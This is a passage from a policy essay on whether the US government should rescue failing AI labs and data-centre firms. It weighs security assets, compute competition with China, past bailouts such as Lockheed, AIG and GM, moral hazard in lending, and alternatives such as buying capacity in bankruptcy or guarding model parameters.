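The buyers were a bigger security problem. A Hong Kong company, Hutchison Whampoa, and a Singaporean partner wanted to buy control of Global Crossing. Hutchison dropped out in 2003 because the government committee that reviews foreign takeovers opposed its involvement, and the Singaporean company bought the stake after accepting security conditions. In 2012 the American battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt after receiving more than $100 million in federal grants. A Chinese company, Wanxiang, bought most of it for about $257 million, but an American firm bought the military business. The government can therefore keep sensitive assets away from a foreign buyer without rescuing the company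 that owned them.

Unfinished sites would fare worse than working data centres. Contractors leave when nobody pays them, and permits or places in the queue for a grid connection can lapse. If demand had fallen, a buyer might also prefer not to finish a half-built site. Losing these sites would matter for security only if the country needed their capacity soon.

Research teams can break up within weeks, especially if much of their pay was in shares that are now worthless. The country keeps the researchers who move to another American lab. But a foreign researcher on an H-1B work visa generally has 60 days to find a new employer, which could be difficult if every lab was cutting jobs. Extending those visas would cost almost nothing and could keep more talent in the country than a large loan to the researchers' employer would.

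Model parameters need the most care. A failing lab might lay off the people who guard them, and a bankruptcy court usually tries to get creditors the best price for the company's assets. The committee that reviews foreign takeovers could object to a Chinese buyer, but it has no power over an American investment fund that buys a frontier model and stores it carelessly. Once a thief has one copy, the government cannot undo the theft by buying the model later.

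### Whether rivals could take over

If OpenAI alone failed in a market like that of late 2026, when customers were already waiting for capacity, other companies would probably take over its chips and hire many of its staff. David Sacks's argument against a bailout is strong in this case, though some agencies would have to adapt classified work to another company's model.

The argument is weaker if many companies fail together, and their dependence on one another makes that more likely. *Jensen out* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026) describes Nvidia's chips, investments and guarantees as supporting companies worth trillions of dollars. A crash that hurt Nvidia would weaken its customers' credit as well as its own.

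Even then, some frontier developers would probably survive an "all fail" outcome. Alphabet and Meta could, because they have large advertising businesses, even if specialist labs and neoclouds went bankrupt. The more likely loss is several years of new data-centre construction.

That loss would take time to affect the balance with China. Suppose America starts with 11 times China's compute, the ratio in the study that Anthropic cites, then stops buying chips completely. America loses a sixth of its original stock every year, while China's doubles:

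| Years after American building stops | American compute | Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 1 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 8 |

America would still have almost twice as much compute after two years, but would be behind after three. The example is pessimistic, because some building would continue and chips bought in a boom are mostly new. A government would therefore have months to decide what it needed, and a sharp fall in share prices alone would not be a reason to hurry.

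A crash could also help China more directly. Nvidia would have unsold chips, bankrupt neoclouds would be selling used ones, and Chinese labs would want both. Nvidia might press for looser export controls to make up for lost American sales. Enforcing the controls on used chips would cost the government far less than paying every American owner to keep its chips.

### Security and the stock market

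Another argument for a rescue is that a crash would hurt the whole economy. Investors who had lost money would spend less, lenders might fail and construction workers would lose their jobs. These are good reasons for a government to act, but it could cut interest rates, support the unemployed or protect bank depositors without saving data centres, which could go to new owners.

A financial problem can occur without a security problem, and vice versa. If AI shares halved but every data centre kept running, the country would have a financial problem but hardly any security problem. If a small lab with an exceptional codebreaking model went bankrupt, that would matter to intelligence agencies even if it barely affected share prices.

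In November 2026 Trump combined the two concerns. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs. By 20 November the company's shares had fallen by a third in less than two weeks, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was more than 10% below its recent high (Condon, 2026, *Nvidia's comeback bet*). Trump pressed the board to bring Huang back, and it did on 23 November. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% that day.

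*Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that Trump was worried about the stock market and also feared that a Chinese company might hire Huang, putting America behind Beijing. Officials offered Nvidia assurances before Huang returned, according to *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (CBS News, 2026). A week later Trump was taking credit, as reported in Fox Business's *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang* (Casiano and Sorace, 2026).

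Security was also a reason to be cautious about bringing Huang back. American officials suspected that one of the women was a Chinese spy, and investigations were still under way. Falling shares are a better explanation for the hurry than the contest with China. Trump also had money at stake, having reported Nvidia holdings worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025.

Nobody spent public money in this case. But the president treated the loss of a third of Nvidia's market value partly as a matter of national strength, even though America had lost no chips. In a real crash, officials could easily use the security argument to justify a rescue meant mainly to support share prices.

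The government may also have a more direct interest in OpenAI's survival. According to Hong, the Ohio campus is supposed to have about 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired power. This appears to be the plant whose income the American and Japanese governments have agreed to share, so the government could lose income if it let OpenAI, the plant's main customer, fail.

### What earlier rescues cost

In 1971 Congress guaranteed up to $250 million of loans to Lockheed, one of the country's biggest military contractors, in a plan that passed the Senate by a single vote. Lockheed made missiles and military transport aircraft, but its immediate problem was the TriStar, a civilian airliner whose British engine maker, Rolls-Royce, had just gone bankrupt. The security argument therefore helped Lockheed finish a commercial product. Lockheed repaid its lenders, and the government collected about $30 million in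 fees. The TriStar still lost a lot of money, and Lockheed stopped making it in the 1980s.

The rescues of 2008 and 2009 were far larger, and their results varied:

| Rescue | Public support | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed | Guarantees of up to $250 million | Gain of about $30 million in fees |
| Banks, through the Treasury's main share-buying programmes | $245 billion | Recovered about $275 billion |
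| AIG, an insurer | Up to $182 billion from the Treasury and Federal Reserve | Gain of about $23 billion |
| Car industry | About $80 billion | Recovered about $71 billion |

These figures make rescues look safer than they were because they leave out what a private investor would have charged for the risk and how the rescues affected later risk-taking.

Waiting to sell was also easier in those cases. The Treasury sold its last AIG shares in 2012 and its last General Motors shares in 2013, after markets had recovered. If a government took over AI chips and waited four years for a better price, the chips would be near the end of their useful lives.

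### How an expected rescue changes lending now

The expectation of a rescue can encourage bad loans years before any rescue happens. Suppose a lender can earn 4% safely, and a data-centre company has a 5% chance of defaulting during the year, in which case the lender would recover 10% of the loan. The lender has to charge about 8.9% to match the safe return on average. If it thinks there is an even chance that the government would cover the loan and interest in full after a default, it needs to charge only about 6.4%.

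On a $10 billion loan, the hope of a rescue saves the company about $250 million a year in interest. Taxpayers take on an expected loss of about $240 million a year, without Congress approving it or anyone paying them a fee. A data centre that returns 7.5% would lose money at the interest rate lenders charge when they expect no rescue, but make money at the lower rate they charge when they think one is possible. The hope of a rescue can therefore get the data centre built, which adds to the number of failures if demand falls.

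Feeley predicts that Washington won't let AI data centres "go dark" because it already treats compute as strategic. Lenders may hope for a rescue, but they evidently don't count on one. If most were sure of it, they would hardly care which data centre they financed, and in 2026 they cared a great deal. In March CoreWeave arranged a loan secured on chips at 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. By August it was paying 5.5 points above the benchmark on its newest such loan, where the customers had weaker credit. Debt for a New Mexico campus that Oracle leases fell to about 80 cents on the dollar after Oracle gave notice that it might defer rent.

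Nvidia's shareholders also provided some discipline, because they could sell their shares when they disliked the idea of a $250 billion guarantee. The company soon made a smaller promise. Taxpayers can't sell their stake in a federal guarantee, and it may already be in force by the time they can vote on it.

Promising never to rescue anyone is only a partial solution, because a government can break the promise in a crash. Lenders are more likely to believe the promise if officials have a plan for keeping essential computers running and models secure after a bankruptcy. Without such a plan, even officials who made the promise sincerely might later see no alternative to a bailout.

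### The political dispute

Opposition to a bailout came from both parties in the autumn of 2026. On 28 October two House Democrats, Greg Casar of Texas and Maxine Waters of California, presented a resolution against one. It would not be binding (Luckey 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). The resolution (Casar 2026) opposes federal money, debt guarantees and special emergency lending for insolvent AI companies and for financial firms caught up in their losses. It calls for failed AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy and for help to go to harmed Americans instead.

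The resolution also gives strong reasons to worry about a crash. It values ten or fewer AI-related giants at more than $27 trillion together, over 80% of America's yearly output. A critic could argue that a government facing losses on that scale should keep every tool available. But a 2010 law already bars the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to insolvent firms, and the resolution doesn't oppose helping workers or winding up a bank in an orderly way. The harder case is a sound bank that runs short of cash during a panic. Refusing to lend to it because it had financed some data centres could spread the damage.

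Conservatives raised similar objections. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz (2026) compares the data-centre boom with the "too big to fail" rescues of 2008 and 2009 and says Republicans are leading the way to another rescue. In *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, Bolt (2026) urges Republicans to adopt the Democrats' position. Kyrylenko (2026) argues in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that government shareholdings would be a problem in themselves because they would concentrate power in Washington.

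A few people in the industry expect the state to step in anyway. Feeley quotes Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, as saying that AI labs' legal liabilities leave them no choice but to ask the government to "nationalise us, please". Karp was talking about liability for harm. Feeley extends the remark to lenders who misjudged demand for data centres, but it doesn't support rescuing them.

In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue from the left that a bailout has already begun. They use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which give a company cash or a guarantee, and covert ones, which help it through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competitors. They say the covert kind includes a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November and a proposal to limit liability for cyberattacks.

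Applying the word to permits stretches it too far. A faster permit doesn't make taxpayers repay anyone's debts, and a power line is useful whether or not OpenAI survives. The criticism of financial rules is stronger. After 2008, regulators made firms that package loans into bonds keep some of the risk. In July 2026, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted certain data-centre debt from that rule. If the loans go bad, more of the losses may fall on pension funds and other investors, and a government would find it harder to refuse them a rescue.

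### Alternatives to rescuing shareholders

Shareholders don't keep a data centre running, so there is rarely a security reason to protect them. A government can support the parts of a failed company that matter and leave the old losses with the people who invested in it:

| Option | What the country keeps | Who bears the old losses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuing the company and its owners | The whole company | Taxpayers | Encourages the next reckless investment |
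| Buying or renting capacity cheaply | Chips, buildings and power | Shareholders and lenders | Agencies may not have enough work for it |
| Lending during bankruptcy | A working company and its staff | Shareholders and most lenders | The company may fail again |
| Guarding model parameters | The model and its secrecy | Shareholders and lenders | Doesn't keep the research team |
| Temporary public ownership | The whole company | Shareholders and most lenders | Taxpayers cover new losses |

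If agencies need the capacity, the simplest choice is to buy it in a slump. If a data centre had $10 billion of debt but was worth only $3 billion, the government could buy the building and chips at auction for $3 billion instead of repaying the debt. It would also have to pay for power and staff, and an ordinary commercial site would suit only unclassified work.

A loan during bankruptcy makes more sense when a team would otherwise break up or an unfinished site would deteriorate. The new lender is usually repaid before the existing ones, which makes the loan safer than a bailout before bankruptcy. General Motors received about $30 billion this way in 2009, when private lenders were too frightened to lend. Its main business left bankruptcy after 40 days, and the old shareholders lost their entire investment.

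OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in half a year, according to Elizabeth Warren's 2025 letter. At that rate, keeping it open for 40 days would cost about $3 billion. Its spending has grown since then, so the cost could be several times higher, but it would still be much less than the $105 billion that Nvidia has guaranteed.

Guarding the parameters would be cheaper still. The government could pay the security staff until a sale, and ask the court to accept only buyers who could protect the model. Agreeing on protections beforehand would be better. A defence contract with a frontier lab could require the lab to set aside money for security in case it failed, and give the government a protected copy of any model the government relied on.

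Temporary public ownership is the most drastic of the narrower options. Britain used it when the engine maker Rolls-Royce collapsed in 1971. The government let the old company go into receivership, a form of insolvency, then bought its aircraft-engine business, which the armed forces needed, but not its car business. This protected the engine business without paying all the old company's debts, but the temporary ownership lasted sixteen years, until the government sold Rolls-Royce in 1987. An AI lab would be harder to hold for that long, because it would need new chips every few years to keep up.
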